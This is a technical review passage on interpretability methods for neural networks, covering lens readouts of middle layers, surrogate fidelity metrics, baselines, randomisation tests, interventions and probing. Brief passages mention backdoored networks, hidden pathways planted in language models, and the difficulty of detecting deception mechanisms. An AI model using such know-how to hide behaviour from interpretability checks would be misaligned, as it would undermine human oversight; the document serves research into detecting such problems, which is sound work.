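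Their findings about the middle layers are stronger, because one of the experiments doesn't use a lens. They gave Pythia-6.9B multiple-choice exam questions, with answers A to D, and reviews to label "positive" or "negative". With the tuned lens, the valid options rose to the top ranks in about the first half of the network, and the choice among them happened in the second half. In the experiment without a lens, they took the vector at one layer from a review prompt and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering an exam question. The model still answered with a letter after an early insertion, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a late one.

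A cut halfway through may therefore preserve the kind of answer required but not the specific answer. On the review task, the lens favoured "positive" on average until the last layer.

The depth needed also varies by token. Punctuation and function words such as "the" and "of" became predictable in early layers, while nouns, verbs and adjectives needed more layers. When the answer to a factual question had several tokens, the first needed the most layers. In "New York City", for example, "New" is harder to predict than the tokens that follow it.

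Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped layers one at a time in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on maths word problems. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the updates later layers computed and almost none on predictions for later tokens, but it affected the current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The logit lens's probabilities began to approach the final ones around the middle of the network, and its top five tokens began to overlap with the final top five. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines the prediction for the current token.

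That refinement matters more for some tasks than for others. In earlier work they cite, removing half of a model's layers had little effect on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but harmed performance in maths. Removing layers can leave the last ones in place, though, so it is a milder change than a cut.

Csordás and colleagues found no sign that harder maths problems, or questions with more reasoning steps, use more layers. This seems to conflict with Gupta and colleagues' argument that harder predictions need more depth. But Gupta and colleagues recorded when the final token became readable, while Csordás and colleagues measured which layers affected later computation. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction: a lens measures how accessible a prediction is, not how important a layer is to producing it. Many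 of the layer-skipping results come from only ten maths problems, so they could miss computations that the model rarely needs.

### Classifiers on a shortened model

Someone who only wants to classify text can drop the late layers. *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models* (2024) cuts a language model at an intermediate layer and fits a logistic regression to that layer's output vector, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. The penalty matters because the vector may contain thousands of numbers, while earlier classifiers of this kind learned from as few as ten examples. The earlier classifiers used the last layer, but the best layer turned out to depend on the task.

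Cutting a language model saves computation. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A cut after layer 16 skips the unembedding matrix and half of the layers, and a yes-or-no readout adds only 4,097 parameters. The shortened model also doesn't have to generate any text.

These classifiers learn from labels, such as whether a message is unsafe, so their scores don't measure fidelity.

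A good score on one dataset also doesn't guarantee that the classifier will work on another. *Latent Debate* (Chen, Yin and Toni, 2025) tested SAPLMA, a small neural network that uses a language model's activations to predict whether the model's answer is false. Its average AUC on three datasets was between 0.78 and 0.80, whichever of four layers it used. But when it was trained on one dataset and tested on five others, its average AUC was 0.69. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, its AUC was 0.49, which is no better than chance.

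### Latent Debate

Chen and colleagues' main aim was to build a surrogate for a language model's true-or-false decisions. Their method combines readouts from many layers and needs no training:

1. Give the model a claim, followed by the words "The statement is True or False:".
2. Take the vectors for the last five or six tokens at every layer except the final one.
3. Apply the unembedding matrix to each vector, as in the logit lens, but keep only the scores for "True" and "False". Convert them to a strength between −1 (false) and 1 (true), and multiply by a weight for that token.
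4. Within each layer, connect the vectors from left to right. Then connect the last vector in each layer to the last vector in the next.
5. Update the strengths along these connections. The sign of the last one, at the top layer, is the surrogate's decision.

If a vector has initial strength s₀, and the strengths of the vectors feeding into it add up to E, its updated strength is

s = tanh(E) + s₀ × (1 − tanh|E|)

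For example, a vector that leans towards "False" with s₀ = −0.4 and receives E = 0.2 ends up at about −0.12.

Chen and colleagues call a connection "support" if the two strengths have the same sign and "attack" if they have opposite signs. These labels make the diagram easier to follow, but they don't affect the result, because the "debate" is a fixed sequence of steps that add up the signed strengths and squash the sums.

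They tested the surrogate on 500 claims from each of six datasets. These are the average percentages of claims on which each method agreed with the language model:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| one vector chosen at random | 70.5 | 70.8 | 67.8 |
| average of all vectors | 80.0 | 90.8 | 90.0 |
| majority vote | 80.0 | 92.3 | 87.9 |
| Latent Debate | 83.6 | 92.4 | 96.6 |
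| last token at the second-to-last layer | 87.0 | 97.2 | 95.4 |

The last row is an ordinary logit lens, applied just before the final layer, and it beats Latent Debate on two of the three models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not significantly more faithful than simpler ones. They argue that a single vector is the wrong comparison because it doesn't represent the model's internal structure. But the agreement scores only compare final decisions, so they don't show that the debate represents that structure either. Adding more connections between the vectors, which might seem closer to how a transformer works, lowered agreement on Llama 3.1 8B from 84% to as little as 48%.

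Some of the agreement may also be easy to achieve. On the MuSiQue dataset, averaging, majority voting and Latent Debate each agreed with Llama 3.1 8B on 77.0% of claims. This would happen if all three gave every claim the same answer. The comparison doesn't include a baseline that always answers "True" or always answers "False", which would show how much of the agreement comes from the model favouring one answer.

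The pattern of disagreement between layers may be more useful than the decision itself. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to predict when the language model's answer was false, using features such as how much the strengths vary. Variation in the middle layers was the most informative feature. The classifier had the same average AUC as SAPLMA, 0.82, but transferred better to new datasets, averaging 0.75 against SAPLMA's 0.69.

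Replacing the logit lens with the tuned lens in step 3 raised average agreement on three datasets from 86.6% to 93.2%, but lowered the AUC for detecting false answers from 0.87 to 0.67. Chen and colleagues suggest that fitting the middle layers to the final output may distort information about whether a claim is true. But the comparison may be unfair, because the two sets of results may come from different models. The tuned lens was for Llama 3 8B Instruct, while the logit lens's agreement figures are identical to those reported for Llama 3.1 8B.

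## Measuring whether the surrogate agrees with the network

An agreement score like Latent Debate's means little without a baseline. A score of 84% would be good if a surrogate that always gave the same answer scored 50%, but poor if that surrogate scored 80%. The baseline matters more for surrogates at a cut than for most others, because the cut itself raises agreement.

### What to count

For a classifier, the simplest measure is the share of inputs on which both models give the same answer:

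agreement = matching answers / all inputs

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) used it to study distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network.

Suppose a network and two surrogates, A and B, classify 500 photographs of dogs and 500 of cats:

| True class | Network's answer | A: dog | A: cat | B: dog | B: cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
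| dog | dog | 440 | 10 | 400 | 50 |
| dog | cat | 10 | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| cat | dog | 40 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| cat | cat | 10 | 440 | 50 | 400 |

Each of the three models is right on 900 photographs, but A agrees with the network on 960 (440 + 40 + 40 + 440) and B on only 800. The difference is clearest on the 100 photographs that the network gets wrong, where A gives the same wrong answer 80 times and B never does. When there are more than two classes, this second measure, agreement on the network's errors, should count only identical wrong answers.

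Even unrelated models often agree if both are accurate. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, and make their mistakes independently, agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of photographs. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, corrects for this by comparing the surrogate with a stated reference model:

skill = 1 − (surrogate's disagreement with the network) / (reference's disagreement with the network)

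Burger measures disagreement by the squared difference between probabilities, but the formula also works with the share of mismatched answers. With the independent model as the reference, A has a skill of 1 − 4/18 = 0.78. B has a skill of 1 − 20/18 = −0.11, so it disagrees with the network more often than an unrelated classifier of the same accuracy would.

Matching answers can hide different probabilities. The average KL divergence compares all of them:

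KL = average over inputs of Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

Here pₖ is the network's probability for class k and qₖ is the surrogate's. If the network gives "dog" 0.6 and the surrogate gives it 0.9, they predict the same class, but the divergence is 0.31 (using natural logarithms). The divergence is 0.0008 if the network gives "dog" 0.51 and the surrogate gives it 0.49, even though they predict different classes. Both measures are therefore worth reporting.

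For a network that outputs a number, such as a price, the usual measure is R²:

R² = 1 − (average squared difference between surrogate and network) / (variance of the network's outputs)

R² is 1 when the surrogate matches the network perfectly and 0 when it always predicts the network's average output. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses R² to score surrogates that cover the neighbourhood of one input.

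Partial rules need a precision score as well as a coverage score. Precision is the share of the inputs a rule covers on which the network's output matches the rule's. If a "dog" rule covers 200 of 1,000 photographs and the network classifies 190 of them as dogs, the rule's precision is 95% and its coverage is 20%. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) searches for the shortest rule whose precision is above a threshold. *MAnchors* (2025) describes a later version of the search that looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those that probably meet the threshold.

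Low coverage also makes precision hard to measure. A rule that matches the network on all 20 test inputs it covers could still disagree with it on up to 14% of such inputs, at 95% confidence. With five inputs, the limit is 45%. Both figures assume that the test inputs weren't used to choose the rule.

### Agreement near the decision boundary

A surrogate can agree well with the network on average but poorly on the inputs that matter most. Burger trained a small network to separate two interlocking crescents of points and chose 50 locations close to its decision boundary. At each location, Burger fitted a logistic regression to the network's outputs on random points around it, then compared the two models on new points.

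The average squared difference between the surrogate's and the network's probabilities was 0.054 overall but 0.109 within a distance of 0.3 from the location the surrogate was supposed to explain. Only 4.3% of the points were that close, so they barely affected the overall average. The surrogate's skill relative to a constant prediction was 0.74 overall and 0.26 near that location.

A test set of mostly easy photographs could hide the same problem in a surrogate at a cut. One way to check is to report agreement separately for images where the network's top two scores are close.

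### Why a cut raises agreement

The surrogate and the network share their early layers, so they also share the errors that arise there. If the retained part turns a photograph of a husky into activations typical of wolves, the tail and the readout will probably both classify it as a wolf. The surrogate reproduces the error, but its readout does not explain it. Matching the network's errors is therefore weaker evidence for a surrogate at a late cut than for one built directly on the inputs.

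Agreement is much harder to achieve when the surrogate and the network share no layers. Stanton and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 to imitate another ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100. The student could have matched its teacher exactly by learning the same weights, but the two agreed on only 77% of test images. Even after 5,000 passes through the training images, they agreed on just 83% of those images. Agreement on them rose to nearly 100% when the student started from a mixture of 37.5% teacher weights and 62.5% random ones. A surrogate at a cut retains some of the original network's weights, so its fidelity isn't comparable with that of a model trained from scratch.

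The other reason is that, as in the tunnel experiments, the classes are often well separated before the last layer. Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2022), in *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers*, tested about the simplest readout possible. They averaged the activations of each class's training images at a layer, then assigned every image to the class with the nearest average. Their score for layer j is

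mismatch(j) = share of images for which the nearest class average at layer j differs from the network's answer

The mismatch generally fell from layer to layer in ResNets trained on small images and in a language model trained to classify sentences. Parker, Onal and Stengel (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, report that simple datasets need only the shallower layers, while harder ones need the whole network. So on an easy task, almost any readout may agree closely with the network, even when the cut is fairly early.

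Late separation isn't guaranteed, though. For fully connected networks trained on photographs of house numbers, *The Sign Code* (2026) reports that the nearest-average readout classified at most about 70% of test images correctly, compared with about 80% for the full networks. The two must therefore have disagreed on at least about 10% of the images.

### Baselines

Several deliberately weak models help show where a surrogate's agreement comes from. Apart from the first and last, each should use the same kind of readout, with the same size limit, fitted to the same network's answers:

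- **A constant answer.** This shows how much agreement comes from the network favouring one class.
- **The readout on raw inputs.** If it does nearly as well, the explanation doesn't need the retained part.
- **The readout on a retained part with random weights.** This separates the effect of training from the effect of merely passing the image through many filters.
- **The readout one layer earlier.** This shows what the last retained layer contributes.
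- **A surrogate of another network.** Apply the whole procedure to a separately trained network, then measure how often the result agrees with the first network.

For example, suppose a 20-node tree agrees with the network on 95% of images at the chosen cut, 94% one layer earlier, 60% when the retained part has random weights, and 55% on raw pixels. Training the retained part adds 35 points of agreement, but its last layer adds only one, so the cut could move one layer earlier.

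Random layers are often surprisingly useful. *Self-labelling via simultaneous clustering and representation learning* (2019) lists the accuracy of linear classifiers on each convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet:

| Weights | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 15.6% | 16.8% | 17.4% | 15.6% | 10.6% |
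| trained | 21.6% | 37.2% | 46.9% | 52.9% | 54.4% |

Trained weights give 21.6% accuracy at the first layer, compared with 0.1% for guessing, but random weights achieve nearly three quarters of the trained accuracy there. By the fifth layer, random weights achieve only a fifth of it. The same comparison between trained and random weights works for fidelity.

The last baseline in the list comes from Stanton and colleagues, who trained extra students to imitate unrelated teachers. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well as its own student did. Much of the agreement therefore came from the student and teacher both being good classifiers.

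Measures of readability need baselines too. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) tested sparse autoencoders, a popular way of splitting activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Versions with partly random features scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 for predicting labels from a few features, while fully trained versions scored 0.90 and 0.72. On artificial data with known features, three of four designs accounted for about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. Reconstructing the activations well therefore doesn't show that the features are the right ones.

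### High fidelity without the network's advantage

In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) asks whether a surrogate that matches a network also captures what makes the network accurate. Eshbaugh fits a linear model from the raw inputs to a regression network's outputs and uses the R² as the network's linearity score. This method doesn't cut the network, but the score is the raw-input baseline that a linear readout at a cut would have to exceed.

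The first dataset is artificial, with y = x·sin(x) plus noise for x between −4 and 4. The curve is symmetric around zero, so the best straight line is flat. The network fitted the data closely (R² = 0.98), and its linearity score was −0.01, as expected.

The second dataset contains medical insurance costs. The network had a linearity score of 0.92, so the surrogate matched it closely. These are the R² values for predicting the true costs:

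| Model | R² on true costs |
|---|---|
| network | 0.87 |
| linear model fitted to the true costs | 0.78 |
| linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.67 |

Apart from sampling noise, the surrogate could not have done better than the other linear model, which is the best linear fit to the true costs. But the size of the gap is hard to explain. If both models are the best linear fits to their targets, they differ only by the linear part of the network's errors. A gap of 0.11 in R² would then mean that a linear function of the inputs accounted for about 85% of the network's squared error, and that a linear correction would raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98. Training should have removed such an error. Perhaps the surrogate wasn't the best linear fit, or the scores come from different samples.

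The example still shows why a score of 0.92 can mislead someone who wants to know why the network predicts well. The network beat the ordinary linear model by only 0.09, and the surrogate misses 8% of the variance in the network's outputs. That 8% could contain everything that made the network better than the linear model.

Fidelity is still a reasonable measure of how well a surrogate explains the network, but it is a poor guide to which patterns in the data make accurate predictions possible.

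For the third dataset, California house prices, Eshbaugh trained the network on the middle 80% of the income range and also tested it on the two ends:

| Income group | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

In the highest group, the surrogate matched the network about as well as it did in the middle group, but it predicted prices better than the network did. Eshbaugh attributes the low score in the poorest group to the network being highly nonlinear there. The score could also be low because the network's outputs vary less in that group, since R² divides the squared error by their variance.

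Stanton and colleagues found a similar conflict between fidelity and accuracy. They trained teacher networks on half of CIFAR-100, then trained student networks on the teachers' outputs for either the same half or the other half. Students trained on the other half matched their teachers better on test images but were less accurate. This supports fitting a readout to the network's outputs on images it was not trained on if the aim is to explain the network.

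### Several surrogates that fit equally well

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. It compares this problem to a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found activity that seemed to track the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

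The paper treats every explanation as a surrogate chosen from a set. The researcher decides which questions the surrogate should answer, which surrogates to allow and how to measure errors. The best surrogate e is the one with the lowest

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

For a tree at a cut, each question might be which class the network assigns to a given image, and the set might contain every tree with at most 50 nodes. If D is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, L(e) is the share of images on which the tree and the network disagree.

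Several surrogates can share the lowest error. In the paper's smallest example, units A and B both copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is on. A surrogate that uses only A, only B, or both predicts every output correctly. Choosing the smallest surrogate still leaves two options, because A and B are interchangeable. The paper recommends reporting all the surrogates that fit, instead of picking one arbitrarily.

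Burger found a practical case of this with surrogates for a classifier of census records. Shuffling features in the samples used to fit the surrogates changed which feature looked most important in 16% to 20% of 250 cases, and just drawing a new sample changed it in 8%. Yet the surrogates' average squared disagreement with the classifier stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066.

To guard against dead salmons, the paper proposes a statistical test. Make B copies of the network with random weights, apply the same explanation method to each, and compute

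p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so even a small number of copies can give a significant result.

The paper applies the test to probes, which are small models trained to predict a label from activations. At every layer of the language model BERT, probes did better than chance at predicting whether a film review was positive, but none did significantly better than probes trained on 100 randomised copies of BERT. When probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle layers passed the test.

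In a third experiment, probes predicted the locations of places from the activations of a small language model. The randomised copies kept the original embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. Probes on the embeddings alone reached an R² of about 0.45, which dropped to about 0.38 for probes applied after the random layers. The trained model's last layers did significantly better than the random ones, but most of the information the probes used was already in the embeddings.

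When the test is applied to a surrogate, it is safer to randomise only the retained part of the network and keep the original network's answers as the target. A network with random weights throughout might give almost every image the same answer, which any readout could imitate. The paper calls beating a random network a low bar. Passing shows that training affects the score, but it can't show which of several equally good surrogates is right.

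### Changing activations in the real network

Interventions can break such ties. In the example with A and B, if we set X to 0 and switch A on by hand, the network outputs 1, but the surrogate with only B still predicts 0. Switching on B instead rules out the surrogate with only A in the same way, which leaves the surrogate with both.

Hada and colleagues intervened on a real network when they used their tree to choose which VGG-16 activations to change. A more systematic method is the interchange intervention, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines as giving some variables the values they would have had on a different input. For a surrogate at a cut, it could work as follows:

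1. Run two images, such as a dog and a car, through the retained part.
2. Copy some of the car's activations at the cut into the dog's, and leave the others unchanged.
3. Run both the tail and the readout on the mixed activations.
4. Repeat for many pairs of images and groups of activations, and report how often the two answers match.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) calls this share the interchange intervention accuracy.

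Suppose activations u and v are both high for every dog and low for every car. The tail uses only u, while the readout tests only v. The two agree on every photograph, but copying v alone from a car photograph into the activations for a dog photograph changes the readout's answer to "car" and leaves the tail's answer as "dog". Changing the photograph wouldn't reveal this, because u and v would change together. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a similar case in which a network performs its task perfectly but doesn't match a simple model of the task under such swaps.

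However, mixed activations may be unlike any that a real image produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that this mismatch is common across many kinds of intervention. The mismatch can be harmless, but it can also activate parts of the network that play no role on ordinary inputs.

Checking how far the changed activations are from natural ones may not solve this. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), hidden pathways planted in four language models did nothing on ordinary prompts, but some interventions produced the expected answer through them. Distance from natural activations identified these cases poorly, with an AUC of at most 0.62 on any task. Optimising an intervention to produce a certain answer steered it towards the hidden pathways. An intervention test is therefore more convincing if it copies values from real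 inputs and wasn't tuned to succeed.

### Testing on unfamiliar inputs

A surrogate can also match its network on familiar inputs but fail to match it on new kinds of input. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in sequences with 20 types of bracket. They then compressed the vectors that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to, using as few as four dimensions.

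On new sequences with familiar bracket structures, the simplified and original models made the same prediction almost 100% of the time. On unfamiliar structures, the original still did almost perfectly, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Another simplification, which made the model attend to a single earlier token, stayed faithful to the original on unfamiliar structures. But on sequences nested more deeply than those in training, it did slightly better than the original. Simplifying a model can therefore make it look worse or better at handling new inputs than it is.

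Friedman and colleagues saw a similar drop with models trained on Java code. Simplifying one attention component reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for other programming languages. They suggest that simplification keeps the most strongly represented features and loses weaker ones that matter mainly on unfamiliar inputs. They simplified parts of a network instead of cutting it, but pooled activations and sparse rules could lose weak features in the same way.

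*Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, recommends testing with inputs that preserve the supposed mechanism but break likely shortcuts. Photographs of bald eagles on roads would test Hada and colleagues' tree in this way. If the tree and the network make the same mistakes on these photographs, the explanation has predicted something new.

The backdoored network that Kaya and colleagues studied shows that no set of test inputs can reveal every unexpected behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly warns that failing to find a mechanism for deception in a simplified copy of a language model doesn't show that the original has none.

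### Drawing the trade-off as a curve

A single fidelity score also leaves out how complex the surrogate is and how many inputs it covers. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, study how these quantities trade off. A smaller region is usually easier to imitate, so a surrogate that covers less can be simpler, more faithful or both. They suggest fixing one quantity and examining the other two:

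- For a fixed coverage, find the most faithful surrogate of each size.
- For a minimum fidelity, see how much larger the surrogate must be as coverage increases.
- For a fixed size, see how fidelity changes with coverage.

In one experiment, they fitted logistic regressions to a network's answers inside circles of different sizes around the same point. As the circle grew, fidelity generally fell and one feature's coefficient changed from negative to positive, so testing a single size would have shown only one sign. They repeated the fit 500 times at each size, with new random points each time, to show how much the fidelity and coefficients varied.

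For surrogates at a given cut, one can plot fidelity against the size of the readout, with a separate curve for each level of coverage. Each curve should include only surrogates on the Pareto frontier, which are those that no other surrogate beats on one measure without doing worse on another. If trees with 10, 20, 40 and 60 nodes have fidelities of 85%, 93%, 95% and 95%, the 60-node tree doesn't belong on the curve because the 40-node tree is smaller and has the same fidelity.

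The curve also needs error bars. A fidelity of 95% measured on 1,000 images has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so small bumps in the curve may be noise. The surrogate's final score should come from images that weren't used to choose it, because the best of many candidates will have scored well partly by luck.

The horizontal axis doesn't show the extra layers that a later cut leaves unexplained. Each cut therefore needs its own curve, labelled with the number of retained layers and plotted alongside the raw-input and random-weight baselines. A 20-node tree with 95% fidelity after layer 7 of VGG-19 explains much more of the network than a tree of the same size and fidelity after layer 16.

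## How surrogates differ from probes and from analysis of the feature space

A probe and a surrogate's readout can be the same kind of model, fitted to the same activations at the same layer. The difference is in what they are fitted to predict. Let h be the activations at the cut for an input x, and let g be the small model. Fitting means choosing g to minimise one of these averages:

probe: average of loss(g(h), y)

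surrogate: average of loss(g(h), f(x))

Here y is a label or some other property of the input, and f(x) is the network's own output. For example, a probe on an image classifier could predict whether a photograph contains snow, even though the classifier never outputs this.

The network's predictions and the true labels differ only on images that the network gets wrong, so Hada and colleagues could fit their oblique tree to the true labels, as one would fit a probe, and still use it as a surrogate.

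### A probe that beats the network

Suppose a network sorts photographs of wolves and huskies, and the cut leaves two units. One is on when there is snow in the photograph, and the other is on when the animal has a long muzzle. Nearly all the wolves in the training photographs stood in snow, so the tail answers "wolf" whenever the snow unit is on and ignores the muzzle unit. These are the counts for 1,000 test photographs:

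| Snow unit | Muzzle unit | Wolves | Huskies | Network's answer | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 430 | 5 | wolf | wolf |
| off | on | 45 | 20 | husky | wolf |
| on | off | 20 | 95 | wolf | husky |
| off | off | 5 | 380 | husky | husky |

The network classifies 850 of the 1,000 photographs correctly. A probe fitted to the true classes relies on the muzzle unit, which predicts the class better, and classifies 950 correctly. But the probe agrees with the network on only 820 photographs and repeats only ten of its 150 mistakes. Anyone who used the probe to explain the network would conclude that the network recognises wolves by their muzzles, and would not expect it to call a husky in snow a wolf.

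A surrogate fitted at the same layer learns the rule "snow, therefore wolf". This rule labels only 850 of the 1,000 photographs correctly, but it matches the network's output on all of them.

A probe can be more accurate than its network, as one of Kaya and colleagues' internal classifiers was by a small margin. The insurance surrogate that Eshbaugh tested matched its network closely but predicted the true costs poorly.

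### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

A probe with enough capacity can learn a task from almost any activations that identify the input, so its accuracy may reflect what the probe learned more than how the network organises information. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model.

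For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag. If "dog" gets tag 17, it has tag 17 in every sentence. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only learn them by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random tags

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
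| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units memorises random tags almost as well. Even the linear probe memorises many of them. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably make the larger probes more selective.

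Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell words apart, which helps with both kinds of tag.

That explanation also points to a weakness in the control. If random tags are easier to learn from some activations than from others, the control score doesn't depend only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after finding that its own method was the least selective on control tasks, while its other tests indicated the opposite.

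### Removing information to see whether the network uses it

Control tasks can't detect the problem with the wolf probe. The muzzle information really is in the layer, and the probe needs no memorisation to find it, but the tail doesn't use it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test for use by removing the information and running the rest of the model:

1. Fit a linear probe that predicts the property from the activations.
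2. Project the activations so that the directions the probe relied on disappear.
3. Repeat until a new linear probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common value.
4. Run the tail on what is left and measure the damage.
5. Compare this with the damage from removing the same number of random directions.

They applied this to the last layer of BERT, whose vectors have 768 numbers. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. These are four of the six properties they tested:

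| Property | Most common value | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grammatical role | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| part of speech (12 types) | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| type of name | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

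The part-of-speech result is convincing because removing random directions did little damage. The result for grammatical role is much less convincing, since removing any 738 of the 768 directions ruins the model. Probes could easily predict where phrases start, yet removing that information did no harm.

In these tests, BERT's input included the word it was predicting, which makes the task unusually easy. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, accuracy was 57.7% before they removed anything. Removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions, so BERT may use phrase boundaries a little after all.

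Correlated properties are a more serious problem. In the wolf network, holding the muzzle unit constant would change none of the answers. But the procedure above would also remove the snow unit, because that unit still predicts the state of the muzzle unit on 820 of the 1,000 photographs. The network would then fail, which would make the muzzle look important.

Elazar and colleagues try to catch such cases by giving the model the correct value of the removed property and retraining its last step. If accuracy recovers, they take this as evidence that losing the property caused the drop. I don't find this check very reassuring, because a retrained tail given the muzzle's length would be right on 95% of the wolf photographs, even though the original tail never used it. On BERT, accuracy rose above its original level for four of the six properties, so the retrained step was evidently doing something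 the original had not.

Finding no damage isn't conclusive either, because the procedure removes only what a linear probe can detect, and a tail with several layers might use the rest. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also describes the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a network compensate for a removed component.

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now widely agree that a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the network uses what the probe finds, but they still disagree about what evidence would show this.

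One response has been to remove information more precisely. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares the original removal procedure with two newer ones that change the activations less. With the original, random removal did more damage than removing the property in two of three cases, so those cases gave no evidence that the model used the property. This didn't happen with either of the newer methods. But they can't solve the wolf problem, because any method that leaves no linear trace of the muzzle also has to alter the snow unit, which is correlated with it.

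Control tasks are also still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents selectivity as the standard baseline. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to probes that predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will help when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning help more often, and a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position, so one control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, with an average AUC gain of about 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

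Probe accuracy can also be too high to be informative. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe distinguished spatial questions from logical ones with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, perhaps because the two sets use different words. Interventions pointed to layer 5 as the important one, but the probe could not have singled it out because its accuracy was the same at every layer.

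The most direct evidence comes from changing a probe's inputs and measuring the effect on the model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into features. They ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe's weights, and separately by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responds to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

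Removing features that were on both lists changed 13% of the model's answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that only the probe favoured changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The gap between the first two groups was smaller in repeated runs (10.5% against 5.9%) and smaller still when features were chosen on one half of the data and tested on the other (12.2% against 8.5%). So the features a probe favours matter more than random ones, but the probe's weights are a poor guide to which matter most. Accounting for each feature's activity as well as its weight raised the share of changed answers to 17.6%.

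The gap between what can be read from a model's activations and what the model uses also depends on the model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether linear maps could recover relations such as which category a word belongs to, and whether the same directions controlled the model's predictions. Two Llama models scored fairly well on both tests, but Qwen3 14B often did reasonably on the first and badly on the second. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) is generally more optimistic about linear methods, and notes that researchers have used directions found by probes both to read models and to steer them.

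This matters little to someone who only wants a detector, because a probe that reliably recognises a bend in the road is useful whether or not the driving network relies on the same signal.

### Which objections also apply to surrogates

The objection about unused information applies less to a surrogate, because the tail computes the network's answer from the activations at the cut, which must therefore contain everything that determines the answer. But the readout may still rely on different activations from those the tail uses if the two sets are correlated, so surrogates need intervention tests as much as probes do.

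A readout with enough capacity to relearn the whole tail is still faithful, so its high score is not misleading, but it is no easier to understand than the tail. Random labels would also be a weak control for an image surrogate. Hewitt and Liang's control works because the same words recur in the test sentences. Every test photograph is new, so a readout that had memorised random labels for the training photographs would do no better than chance on the test set.

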